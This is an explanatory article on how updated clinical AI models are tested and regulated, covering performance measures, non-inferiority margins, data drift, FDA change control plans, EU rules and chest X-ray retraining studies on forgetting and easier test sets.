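# Testing whether an adaptive clinical AI model still works as intended after updates

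## What has to be checked when a clinical model changes

A clinical AI model is software that turns patient data into a risk estimate, a diagnosis or a warning. Some developers and hospitals keep changing a model after doctors have begun to use it. They may retrain it on data from newer patients, or recalibrate it, which means rescaling its predicted risks to fit the outcomes observed since. The tests that justified the first release covered only the original version, so after each change it is uncertain again whether the model is good enough for patients.

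*Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a 2019 discussion paper from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, describes a hypothetical alarm for intensive care. The software receives a patient's electrocardiogram, blood pressure and blood-oxygen signal from the bedside monitor and sounds an alarm when it detects a pattern typical of the onset of physiological instability. The manufacturer wants to make two kinds of change later, one to even out performance across groups of patients and the other to cut false alarms without missing more real episodes. FDA gives no timetable, so we assume here that the manufacturer retrains the alarm every three months.

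If the manufacturer left the alarm unchanged after release, it would be a locked model, which always gives the same output for the same input and does not change with use. If the manufacturer retrains the alarm every quarter, then tests and numbers each release, it is an adaptive model. A continuously learning model has no separate releases. Its parameters change as each new patient's data arrive, so the alarm may change within a single day. In *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026) treat adaptive models as the versioned kind of continual learning and note that versions give testers clear points at which to work. FDA's glossary of digital health terms, however, lists "adaptive model" as a synonym for continual learning. Here, "adaptive" always describes a model that changes in distinct versions while its clinical task stays the same.

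Most medical AI now in use is effectively locked rather than adaptive, according to *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, a 2026 review of AI in gynaecological cancer. China's regulator does not allow a device to learn during use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, but a manufacturer can still release a retrained version under the rules for software updates.

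### Fidelity, proper function and the safety mechanism

When the next version of the alarm is ready, the update can be checked for fidelity, which here means agreement between what the adaptation mechanism did and what its plan specified. The adaptation mechanism is the whole procedure that turns new data into a new version, from selecting and labelling records to retraining, testing and release. In the United States, the plan may be a predetermined change control plan, which FDA authorises in advance. Fidelity has no settled regulatory definition, and FDA's glossary has no entry for it. An auditor can check it largely from logs and documents, for example by looking at whether the training records met the inclusion rules or whether the engineers altered only the parts of the model that they had listed.

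The new version functions properly if it meets its stated clinical performance and safety requirements in the patients it serves. Paperwork cannot show whether it does, so somebody has to run the new version on patients whose true condition the hospital knows.

Evaluators also have to check what would have happened if the new version had been bad. A safety mechanism is a rule or device, fixed in advance, that blocks, limits, flags or reverses an update. It might be a minimum sensitivity that every version must meet before release, or a rollback to the previous version when monitoring detects a problem.

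An updated model can pass one of these checks and fail another. In one of FDA's scenarios, the manufacturer collects data as planned, retrains the alarm, tests it on a separate dataset and finds fewer false alarms at the same sensitivity. The update appears to satisfy both fidelity and proper function, as far as one dataset can show. In another scenario, the manufacturer again retrains as planned, hoping for better sensitivity. Sensitivity and false alarms don't change, but the new version achieves the same sensitivity 15 minutes before instability begins. This looks like a clinical gain, but the plan covered detecting instability that has already begun, and its test methods don't suit a claim about predicting it. FDA may therefore want to review a new plan before the manufacturer can make the change. Engineers can also follow a plan exactly and end up with a worse alarm, because the plan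 set a poor target or drew on the wrong patients.

Neither scenario shows whether the safety gate works, because both candidates performed at least as well as their predecessors. A gate that approved every update would have approved them too. To find out whether a gate works, a developer has to deliberately submit bad versions or wait for one to occur.

### Four measures in ten patients

Checking whether a model works properly requires numbers. The table lists ten invented patients, four of whom became unstable, and the risk of instability that two versions of the alarm predicted for each. Version 2's predicted risk is exactly half of version 1's for every patient. Both versions go off at a predicted risk of 50% or more.

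| Patient | Became unstable | Risk, version 1 | Risk, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 90% | 45% |
| B | yes | 80% | 40% |
| C | no | 60% | 30% |
| D | yes | 50% | 25% |
| E | no | 40% | 20% |
| F | yes | 30% | 15% |
| G | no | 20% | 10% |
| H | no | 10% | 5% |
| I | no | 10% | 5% |
| J | no | 10% | 5% |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. Version 1 flags A, B and D but misses F, so its sensitivity is 3 out of 4, or 75%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model does not flag. Only C sets off a false alarm, so specificity is 5 out of 6, or 83%. A nurse cares more about the positive predictive value, which is the share of alarms that are correct, in this case 3 out of 4.

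The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so it can be calculated without choosing an alarm threshold. Four unstable and six stable patients make 24 pairs of one unstable and one stable patient. Version 1 ranks the unstable patient higher in 21 of them. In the other three, it ranks D below C, F below C and F below E. Its AUC is therefore 21/24, or 0.875. A model that ranks at random scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

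Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which outcomes occur. Version 1's predicted risks for the ten patients add up to 4.0 expected cases, and four patients became unstable. The four highest risks average 70%, and three of those four patients (75%) became unstable. The six lowest average 20%, and one of those six patients (17%) became unstable. A real calibration check needs far more than ten patients but uses the same arithmetic.

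Version 2 ranks the ten patients in the same order, so its AUC is still 0.875, and a developer who compared the two versions on AUC alone would see no difference. But its predicted risks add up to 2.0 expected cases, when four occurred. No patient's predicted risk reaches 50%, so the alarm never sounds and sensitivity falls from 75% to zero.

A model's AUC can stay the same even when its probabilities are wrong. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) shows this with ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUC, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then be advised against advanced surgery. ADNEX itself underestimated risk, though less severely. In 894 women from outside its development data, it had an AUC of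 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than it had predicted. At the usual threshold of 10%, it flagged 414 of the 434 cancers (95% sensitivity) and 164 of the 460 benign tumours (64% specificity). That threshold reflects a medical judgement that up to nine unneeded advanced operations are acceptable for each one that a patient needs, so it is only appropriate if a predicted risk of 10% is really about 10%. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated the model, sensitivity rose and specificity fell. Simple recalibration of this kind cannot change the AUC because it keeps every patient's rank.

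### Approving a new version

Developers test a model on a holdout dataset, a set of labelled patient records that they keep out of training and use only for testing. An unscored holdout group is different. It consists of patients for whom the hospital deliberately produces no score, so that the score cannot influence their care. The labels in a holdout dataset come from a reference standard, which is the diagnosis, outcome or expert reading that developers treat as correct. For the alarm, two intensive-care doctors might review each patient's chart afterwards and agree on whether and when instability began.

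Reference standards often take a long time to become available. *Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI* calls this delay "ground truth lag" and concludes that reassessment has to proceed in stages. A model that predicts death within 90 days, for example, cannot be trained or tested on patients admitted in the latest quarter, because their follow-up is incomplete. If the manufacturer tests every version on the same holdout patients, the versions may gradually come to fit those patients in particular. But Burgon and colleagues warn that if it uses new patients each time, a better score may only mean that the new test set is easier.

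An update need not beat its predecessor on every measure. Suppose the current alarm catches 90% of episodes and a new version halves the false alarms. Doctors would probably welcome the new version if it caught nearly as many episodes. The non-inferiority margin is the largest acceptable loss of performance, fixed in advance. With a margin of 2 percentage points, the new version passes only if the data rule out a loss of 2 points or more. If it catches half a point fewer episodes in the test, with a confidence interval (the range of true differences compatible with the data) from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 0.8, it passes. On a smaller holdout dataset, the same half-point loss might have an interval from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 1.6, and the new version would fail even though it may be good enough.

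The more dangerous mistake is a false approval, in which the test passes a version whose true loss is at least as large as the margin. Testing at the 5% level keeps the probability of that mistake to 5% for any single test. Quarterly updates over five years mean twenty tests. Suppose that each of the twenty candidates is just bad enough to deserve rejection, and that the tests are independent. Each test then rejects correctly with probability 0.95, and

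1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.36 = 0.64

so the chance of at least one false approval is about 64%. Statisticians call this probability, for the whole series of tests, the family-wise error rate. FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), a guidance document for drug trials, does the same sum at 2.5% per test and gets about 7% for three tests and about 22% for ten.

The 64% is close to a worst case. If only five of the twenty candidates were unacceptable, the figure would be 23%, and correlated tests may inflate the error less. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni method, divides the permitted error among the tests. Running twenty tests at 0.25% each keeps the total at or below 5%, but each test then needs many more patients. More refined procedures exist for a series of tests over time, but they control the error rate only if all the data come from one unchanging distribution, according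 to *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), and hospital data seldom do.

### Drift, and why locking the model does not help enough

Drift is a change over time in the patients, in the inputs, or in the relation between inputs and outcomes. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) presents the view of an expert group convened by the UK's medical device regulator, and distinguishes three types. In covariate drift, the distribution of the model's inputs, P(X), changes. In target drift, the frequency of the outcome, P(y), changes, as when a pandemic raises the rate of pneumonia. In concept drift, the probability of the outcome given the inputs, P(y|X), changes.

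For the alarm, the mix of patients could change if a new cancer centre next door sends older and frailer people to intensive care. A given blood pressure trace still indicates the same risk, but worrying traces become more common. Rotalinti and colleagues note that a model may still rank such patients correctly while the number who cross its threshold shifts. On the ward, that means more alarms per night. The relation between inputs and outcomes could change if a better treatment makes the same trace less likely to end in collapse. Rotalinti and colleagues give the example of vaccination, which altered the relation between COVID-19 and death. After this kind of change, the model's risk estimates are wrong for individual patients, and it needs recalibration or retraining.

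It is hard to tell from hospital records whether the mix of patients has changed or the relation between their characteristics and outcomes has. Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, studied 25,344 intensive-care admissions in southern Poland between 2010 and 2020. The mix of patients changed, with the share who had cancer rising from 4.7% in the first fifth of admissions to 13.5% in the last. The relations also seemed to change, as 22 of 48 recorded characteristics had an association with death that varied over time. After the researchers adjusted for the other recorded characteristics and for which hospitals were contributing data, only six of the 22 associations still varied. Much of the apparent change in the relations was therefore due to changes in who was in the data, and even the remaining six may reflect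 some unrecorded aspect of severity.

A model's calibration can worsen even if nobody updates the model. Liberski and colleagues fitted a model to the first four-fifths of their admissions and applied it unchanged to the last fifth. Its AUC on the last fifth was 0.795, slightly higher than on the data used to fit it. But it predicted that 44.4% of the patients would die, and 40.5% did, a difference of roughly 200 deaths among 5,069 admissions. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* reports a starker case from population surveys, a model of severe tooth loss that its developers froze in 2016. By 2024 its AUC had fallen only from 0.864 to 0.850, but the number of actual cases for every 100 predicted had fallen from about 101 to 79. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) calls this pattern calibration drift.

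A model's performance can change for reasons unrelated to the patients. Rotalinti and colleagues describe a breast-screening model that began to recall three times as many women after a software update to the mammography machine subtly altered the images, although the model itself had not changed.

Locking a model removes the question of fidelity, since there are no updates to audit. The model may still stop working properly, so someone needs a way to detect decay. Any repair brings the question of fidelity back because it creates a new version, even if a hospital only lowers all predicted risks by a fixed step. It is less clear whether such a change legally counts as an update. In *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) observe that developers may struggle to tell when routine recalibration is "maintenance" and when it is a regulated modification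 that could need further review.

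## The US change control plan: stating in advance what an update may do

In the United States, a manufacturer can settle part of that question before the first release by writing a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lists the changes it intends to make to a device and the tests each must pass. If FDA authorises the plan together with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes later without a new submission for each. The plan can include recalibration. IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), a document from an international forum of device regulators, includes planned maintenance among the changes a plan may cover. Changes too minor to need FDA's review stay outside the plan, and the manufacturer simply records them.

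A plan also gives auditors a fixed standard for checking fidelity, so nobody has to judge afterwards what good retraining would have looked like.

FDA first described such plans in its 2019 discussion paper, and Congress wrote them into law in December 2022. According to Al-Faruque (2026), in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, FDA had already been accepting them for some time by then. FDA issued draft guidance in April 2023 and the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024. Little changed between the two versions. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, found the new title most noteworthy, because FDA broadened it from machine learning to all AI. FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 and still recommends the same three parts.

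The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan is. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction. But a manufacturer may decide not to make a planned change.

### The three parts of a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the reason for it. FDA recommends limiting the list to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The manufacturer might plan to retrain the model on new patients, accept images from another make of scanner, or improve performance in a group for which it had too little data. The changes must stay within the device's intended use. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the model and whether people or the software will implement each update. FDA will consider plans for automatic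 updates and suggests that manufacturers limit these updates.

The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will carry out each change, from collecting data to releasing the new version. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together. Two changes can each pass their own test but cause a problem when combined. Suppose the manufacturer of the intensive-care alarm retrains it to ignore very brief dips in blood pressure, and separately adapts it to a new monitor that smooths the signal. With both changes in place, a real fall in pressure might look like a brief dip, and the alarm would ignore it.

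The table shows what an auditor could check with access to the full plan and the manufacturer's records.

| Element of the plan | What the manufacturer states in advance | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each change, its purpose and its expected frequency | Whether the released change was on the list |
| Data rules | Which patients to include, how to set the reference standard, how to keep test patients separate | Whether the records met the rules and no test patient was in the training data |
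| Retraining procedure | What triggers retraining and which parts of the model may change | Whether the trigger occurred and the other parts stayed the same |
| Test design and acceptance criteria | Measures, comparisons, statistical tests and pass marks | Whether a rerun of the analysis gives the same result |
| Release and rollback | How users will hear of the update, what to monitor, when to go back | Whether users received notice and the manufacturer acted on warning signs |
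| Impact assessment | Expected benefits and risks, and a safeguard for each risk | Whether the safeguards were in place |

FDA tells manufacturers to record a test failure they cannot resolve and withhold the update. But they may test again if they trace the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. Retesting is sensible if a data file was corrupted, but every extra attempt gives a bad version another chance to pass. An auditor therefore needs the log of failed tests as well as the final result.

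Rollback appears in the guidance only as a question for manufacturers to consider, "if applicable", so a manufacturer could follow its plan exactly and still have no prepared way to restore the previous version.

### Pass and fail for the intensive-care alarm

In the guidance's intensive-care alarm example, the manufacturer wants to retrain the device so that false alarms fall significantly while sensitivity stays within a non-inferiority margin of the original device's. FDA uses placeholders for the original sensitivity (*y*%) and the margin (*z*%), but says a real plan should give specific criteria whenever possible.

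Take the figures from the earlier example, a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 2 percentage points, and suppose that the manufacturer runs both versions on the same holdout dataset, which contains 1,000 episodes of instability. The plan might then set these criteria:

1. The 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity must lie entirely above −2 points.
2. The 95% confidence interval for the change in false alarms per 100 patient-days must lie entirely below zero.
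3. If a candidate fails either test, the manufacturer records the failure and keeps the current version.

The three candidates below are invented, and the brackets show 95% confidence intervals. Candidate A has the same sensitivity result as the version that passed in the earlier example.

| Candidate | Change in sensitivity, points | Change in false alarms per 100 patient-days | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
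| A | −0.5 (−1.8 to +0.8) | −40 (−52 to −28) | Pass |
| B | −1.0 (−2.4 to +0.4) | −60 (−73 to −47) | Fail on sensitivity |
| C | +0.5 (−0.8 to +1.8) | −5 (−17 to +7) | Fail on false alarms |

The intervals for sensitivity depend on how often the two versions disagree. Candidate A misses 25 episodes that the original caught and catches 20 that the original missed. The change in sensitivity is (20 − 25)/1,000, or −0.5 points. Its standard error is about √(20 + 25)/1,000, or 0.67 points, so the interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 1.3 points, on either side of the change.

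Candidate B fails because the data are compatible with a loss of 2.4 points, which exceeds the margin. But it removes the most false alarms, and the best estimate of its loss is only one point. A manufacturer that had not fixed the margin in advance could be tempted to decide at this stage that a loss of 2.5 points was acceptable.

To make these criteria unambiguous, the plan would also have to define how soon after the onset of instability an alarm must sound to count as catching it, and whether five alarms in ten minutes count as five false alarms or one.

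The choice of comparison also matters. FDA first describes comparing the new version with the original device, but then reports the successful result against "the baseline sensitivity *y*%". These comparisons can disagree if *y* is a number recorded at authorisation. Suppose the original alarm's recorded sensitivity is 90%, but the new test patients are easier and it would catch 94% of their episodes. A new version that catches 91% would look better than the recorded figure, although it is three points worse than the original on the same patients. A clear plan would therefore require the manufacturer to run both versions on the same data. Elsewhere in the guidance, FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the latest one, which makes it harder for small losses to build up unnoticed.

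### One version for every hospital, or one for each

A global update gives every user the same new version. A local update adapts the device to one hospital or even one patient, and FDA recommends that the plan describe the local conditions that justify the update. Local updates can make medical sense. In an experiment with chest X-ray models, Wu and colleagues (*Regulating AI Adaptation*, 2024) found that retraining for a new hospital could improve results there but worsen them at the original one.

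Local updates require far more testing. If twenty hospitals use the alarm and the manufacturer updates it every quarter, global updates produce four versions a year and local ones produce eighty. There are also fewer patients to test each local version on. With 100 episodes instead of 1,000, and the same rate of disagreement between versions, the confidence interval extends about 4 points on either side of the estimate. A new version exactly as sensitive as the original would then fail to meet the 2-point margin in roughly five tests out of six.

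The manufacturer could wait for more data, but this leaves the old version in use for longer. It could widen the margin, but worse versions could then pass. It could also pool results from several hospitals, but this may hide a problem at one of them. An update for a single patient is even harder to test, because no group of patients has used that version. The manufacturer can only test the updating procedure, by applying it to many past patients and measuring how well the resulting versions perform on each patient's later data.

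Global and local changes can also interfere with each other. Once local changes have given twenty hospitals different alarms, the next global update has to modify twenty versions. IMDRF advises manufacturers to consider this interaction carefully and notes that some jurisdictions may not allow local changes.

### How manufacturers use plans, and what the public can check

Before change control plans became available, manufacturers rarely reported retraining. Wu and colleagues found that manufacturers had reported updating under 2% of FDA-authorised AI devices by retraining them on new data.

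Plans are still uncommon. For *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) searched FDA's databases for AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of the 794 they found, 43 (5.4%) had an authorised plan, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The count may be slightly low, because Dabek and colleagues date the first plan to the third quarter of 2023, whereas FDA (2026), in a classification order, dates a class of imaging software "with predetermined change control plan" to 24 February 2023.

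The researchers found that manufacturers had reported a list of modifications for 90% of the plans, a modification protocol for 83%, a way of notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. All four were present for 72%. Among the devices with a notification plan, 70% relied on changes to the labelling or instructions, and only 30% on contacting users directly. These percentages show only whether an element was present, and a manufacturer can report that it has a protocol without giving the sensitivity that a new version must reach.

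FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) database has a public entry for Ceevra Reveal 4, radiology software that FDA cleared on 25 August 2026. (A 510(k) is a submission in which a manufacturer argues that its device is substantially equivalent to one already authorised.) The entry lists the applicant, the type of device and the dates, and has "Yes" beside the field for an authorised change control plan. It does not include the planned changes, test methods or pass marks.

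It does link to a summary of the submission. FDA recommends that these summaries outline the planned changes, the tests, the performance requirements and how users will hear about updates. Manufacturers may leave out trade secrets. But a summary written at clearance cannot show how later updates performed. An update under the plan needs no new submission, so there is no new clearance record, and the manufacturer keeps the test results in its own files. If the manufacturer later applies to FDA for another change, it should summarise the updates made so far, but FDA does not intend to review their adequacy again. Users depend mainly on the revised labelling, which FDA recommends should summarise current performance and the data behind each change.

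Some manufacturers publish more. IMVARIA's Fibresolve reads chest CT scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. Version 1 used the scan alone. Version 2 adds a second neural network and uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, but falls back on version 1 if those details are missing. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Version 2 had to show sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%, the same thresholds version 1 had to meet. The data also had to rule out a drop of 10 percentage points or more from version 1 on either measure.

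The update passed. Version 1 detected 34 of the 83 patients (41.0%) and version 2 detected 37 (44.6%). The confidence interval for the difference ran from a loss of 1.2 percentage points to a gain of 9.1. Specificity rose from 86.6% to 88.0%. The two versions gave different results for ten patients, and version 2 was correct for eight of them.

This is good evidence that the update did not make the software much worse on those patients. But the margin was generous, since the update could have lost nearly 10 points, missing about eight more of the 83, and still passed. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues explain that the manufacturer based the margin on the lower end of the confidence interval around version 1's performance. A smaller first study would have had more uncertainty and so justified a more lenient margin. A margin based on how many missed diagnoses doctors would accept would not have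 this problem.

Patient selection also limits the result. The manufacturer had already used the same 300 patients to validate version 1, and their records came from studies that enrolled patients between 2005 and 2018. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a new independent validation. They report that the plan fixed the margin in advance but do not reproduce the plan, so readers cannot check this.

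### Do plans make updating safer?

The main argument for plans is that slow updating also harms patients. A locked model can lose calibration while its manufacturer waits for permission to repair it. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a society of surgeons, warns that without well-designed plans, repeated submissions could delay beneficial improvements. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues write that under earlier rules an improvement could take years to reach patients. Plans also encourage discipline, because a manufacturer that sets its measures and pass marks before seeing the results cannot later pick whichever measure happened to improve.

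But that second benefit depends on how precise the plan is. FDA's guidance contains many questions about acceptance criteria but no minimum values, and its intensive-care example leaves both numbers blank. Some flexibility is unavoidable because a reasonable margin for a skin-lesion tool may be far too wide for an intensive-care alarm. IMDRF goes a little further, calling for criteria that are quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk and clinically meaningful, but it sets no values either, and its document has no legal force.

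FDA's reviewers see the whole plan and can ask for revisions. If problems remain, FDA may refuse to authorise the device until the manufacturer withdraws the plan. The law also allows FDA to set performance requirements and to require notification if the device stops working as intended. So a threshold that is missing from the public summary may well be in the authorised plan, where reviewers can check it, but hospitals still cannot judge whether it is strict enough. Trade secrecy is a weak reason for withholding thresholds, because a minimum sensitivity or a non-inferiority margin reveals very little about how a company trained its model.

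It is also unclear why so few manufacturers use plans. IMDRF points to the extra preparation, which can delay a product's launch, and suggests that a manufacturer could instead submit a plan with its first change after launch. Dabek and colleagues say the low use may be a missed opportunity to improve devices and conclude that some barriers have yet to be identified.

### Predetermined changes under European rules

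The EU has a similar but less developed procedure. Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment (a check that the product meets the legal requirements) after any "substantial modification" of a high-risk system. It exempts changes that the provider defined during the first assessment and described in the technical documentation. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the Act does not specify how detailed that description must be.

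Medical AI also has to comply with the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has no direct equivalent of the AI Act's "substantial modification". Changes to a device go mainly through the manufacturer's quality system and its notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices. Atmaca, Ul Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR*, compared the regulation with 76 standards and guidance documents and listed the lack of guidance on continuous validation of adaptive algorithms as one of the challenges. The manufacturer of the intensive-care alarm could avoid a new assessment under the AI Act by describing its quarterly retraining in advance, but it would still have to agree with its notified body on how to handle each version under the device rules.

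Lee and colleagues propose that US and European regulators agree on a shared classification of software changes, with separate categories for recalibration, retraining within a fixed architecture and changes to the architecture. Each category would have its own requirements for testing and notification. Fibresolve's second version added a neural network, so it would count as a change to the architecture, even though its manufacturer made the update under a US change control plan without a new submission.

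## Chest X-ray models: separating a better model from an easier test

An updated model may have a higher AUC on new test patients only because those patients are easier to diagnose. Researchers have studied this problem with chest X-rays because large public collections let them run any version of a model on images from any hospital in those collections.

### What retraining gained and lost at three hospitals

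The X-ray experiment by Wu and colleagues dates from 2024, before the FDA finalised its guidance on change control plans. They trained models to detect pneumothorax, a lung collapse caused by air leaking into the chest, using images from one of three US hospitals: Stanford, Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Bethesda. They tested each model at the other two hospitals, retrained it on 5,000 images from one of them, and tested it again at that hospital and the original one.

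| First hospital | Retrained for | AUC at the new hospital, before and after | AUC at the first hospital, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Boston | 0.830 → 0.867 | 0.853 → 0.688 |
| Stanford | Bethesda | 0.823 → 0.835 | 0.853 → 0.632 |
| Boston | Stanford | 0.799 → 0.821 | 0.878 → 0.717 |
| Boston | Bethesda | 0.782 → 0.850 | 0.878 → 0.610 |
| Bethesda | Stanford | 0.727 → 0.809 | 0.835 → 0.739 |
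| Bethesda | Boston | 0.645 → 0.883 | 0.835 → 0.691 |

Before retraining, every model did worse at a new hospital than at its original one. Wu and colleagues put the largest fall at 0.18, although the fall in the last row works out to 0.19. Retraining raised the AUC at the new hospital in all six cases, by 0.075 on average and up to 0.23. But the AUC at the original hospital fell in all six, by 0.176 on average and up to 0.268.

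Computer scientists call this kind of loss catastrophic forgetting. Wu and colleagues retrained on the new hospital's images alone and let every weight change, so nothing in the procedure protected what the model had already learned. They tried only this method, and they note that freezing some layers or mixing the training data differently could change the result.

With the figures in the last row, a developer who tested the original model in Bethesda and the retrained one in Boston would report that the AUC had risen from 0.835 to 0.883, even though the retrained model's AUC in Bethesda had fallen to 0.691.

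### How a test becomes easier

A test can also become easier within one hospital. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a pneumothorax model trained on the Bethesda images. Many of the patients already had a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The model's AUC was 0.94 for pneumothorax cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without, which suggests that it had partly learned to recognise the treatment. Patients without drains need the diagnosis most, because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal. If next year's test set contained more patients with drains, the AUC would probably rise even if the model had not changed.

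The gap is smaller in a newer model. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on top of MedCLIP, a network already trained on X-rays and medical text. The classifier's AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. The true gap is uncertain because another model had labelled the drains in patients without pneumothorax, and it had missed drains in three of the five images the researchers checked.

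### Learning, potential and retention

Burgon and colleagues, who work at FDA but do not speak for it, propose running both the old and the new version on both the old and the new test set. Write S(M | D) for the score of model M on dataset D, with M₁ and D₁ for the old model and test set and M₂ and D₂ for the new ones. The score can be the AUC or any other suitable measure. Two of their three measurements are differences:

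learning = S(M₂ | D₂) − S(M₁ | D₂)

potential = S(M₁ | D₁) − S(M₁ | D₂)

Learning compares the performance of the two models on the same new patients, so a change in the patients cannot account for it. Potential isolates the effect of that change by comparing the old model's performance on the two sets of patients. It is positive if the old model performs worse on the new patients, and negative if it performs better.

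Subtracting one from the other removes the term they share, S(M₁ | D₂):

learning − potential = S(M₂ | D₂) − S(M₁ | D₁)

The right-hand side is the change a developer sees when testing each version on its own current data, so this change always equals learning minus potential.

Retention is an average of the new model's scores on all the earlier test sets, with more weight on recent ones. For a fifth version, with four earlier test sets, it is

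retention = [S(M₅ | D₄) + e^(−λ) S(M₅ | D₃) + e^(−2λ) S(M₅ | D₂) + e^(−3λ) S(M₅ | D₁)] / [1 + e^(−λ) + e^(−2λ) + e^(−3λ)]

The decay rate λ sets how fast old data lose importance. Burgon and colleagues use 0.5, so each test set counts about 61% as much as the next newer one.

Here is an invented example with AUC as the score.

| | Earlier patients | New patients |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.80 | 0.70 |
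| New model | 0.74 | 0.82 |

A developer who tests each version only on its own patients sees the AUC rise from 0.80 to 0.82, a gain of 0.02. But the new patients were much harder for the old model, which would have dropped to 0.70 if the developer had left it in use. Potential is therefore 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10, and learning is 0.82 − 0.70 = 0.12, far more than the gain the developer sees. The update also made performance worse on the earlier patients, where the new model scores 0.74 and the old one scored 0.80. Retention is 0.74 because there is only one earlier test set.

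The visible score can also rise when the model has learned nothing. In an example from Burgon and colleagues, the score rises from 0.6 to 0.8, but the old model also scores 0.8 on the new data. Learning is then zero and potential is −0.2, so the whole improvement came from an easier test. Learning can also be negative while the visible score rises, and they suggest examining the new dataset if that happens.

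The same arithmetic applies to the last row of the hospital table. When Wu and colleagues retrained the Bethesda model for Boston, learning was 0.238, potential was 0.190 and retention was 0.691.

### Three simulated shifts

To try out the measurements, Burgon and colleagues simulated four updates to a model. They used ResNet-18, a fairly small image-recognition network, to classify X-rays by whether the patient had a disease. The images came from two public collections and two types of X-ray detector, and they treated each combination of collection and detector as a population. At every step they trained the model on 1,050 patients, tuned it on 150 and tested it on 300, half of whom had the disease. Each dataset kept some patients from the one before. They repeated the simulation 25 times and averaged the results.

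In the first scenario, one population gradually replaced another. The AUC stayed fairly level, but potential was high at the first update, when images from the second population arrived, and learning rose to match it. This means the old model would have done worse on the new images, but retraining made up for the loss. Retention was stable, so retraining did not make the model forget what it had learned before.

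The researchers then repeated the scenario with every layer frozen except the last, which left the model little capacity to change, and the AUC slowly declined. A developer could not tell from the AUC alone whether the model was forgetting earlier patients or failing to adapt to new ones. Retention stayed fairly stable and learning fell short of potential at every update, which points to a failure to adapt. A developer who assumed the model was forgetting might have restricted it further and made its performance worse.

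The third scenario introduced two new populations, one after the other. The AUC rose unevenly and peaked at the second update. Potential was lowest there, so the high score came more from an easier test than from a better model. At the third update the AUC fell slightly, but learning rose sharply and retention improved, because the model had learned a good deal from a harder population. Anyone choosing a version by AUC alone would have preferred the second update and treated the third as a setback.

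These diagnoses are convincing partly because the researchers designed the shifts themselves. Potential measures only how much worse the old model does on new data, not whether retraining can recover the loss. If a hospital's new images were blurrier, potential would be high, but learning might fall short of it even if the model could change freely. Burgon and colleagues could rule this out in the frozen scenario because an unrestricted model had performed well on the same images. A manufacturer would have to run a similar comparison.

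### Plasticity against stability

The frozen model and the models that Wu and colleagues retrained failed in opposite ways. Plasticity is a model's ability to learn from new data, and stability is its ability to keep what it learned before. More of one usually means less of the other.

*What to Preserve, Where to Adapt* (2026) compares ways of updating a model that outlines structures in gynaecological images. Plain retraining caused severe forgetting. Strongly penalising changes to the weights that mattered for earlier tasks reduced forgetting, but the model then learned less of the new task. Low forgetting alone doesn't show that an update worked, because a model that hardly changes will also forget little. Rehearsal, which mixes some old images into the new training data, gave a better balance between retaining earlier tasks and learning the new one.

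Rehearsal also has drawbacks. In *BBR-Net* (2026), a rehearsal method for outlining structures in heart images forgot much less than plain retraining but scored lower on the new dataset (0.777 versus 0.795). It also worked less well when the datasets came in the opposite order.

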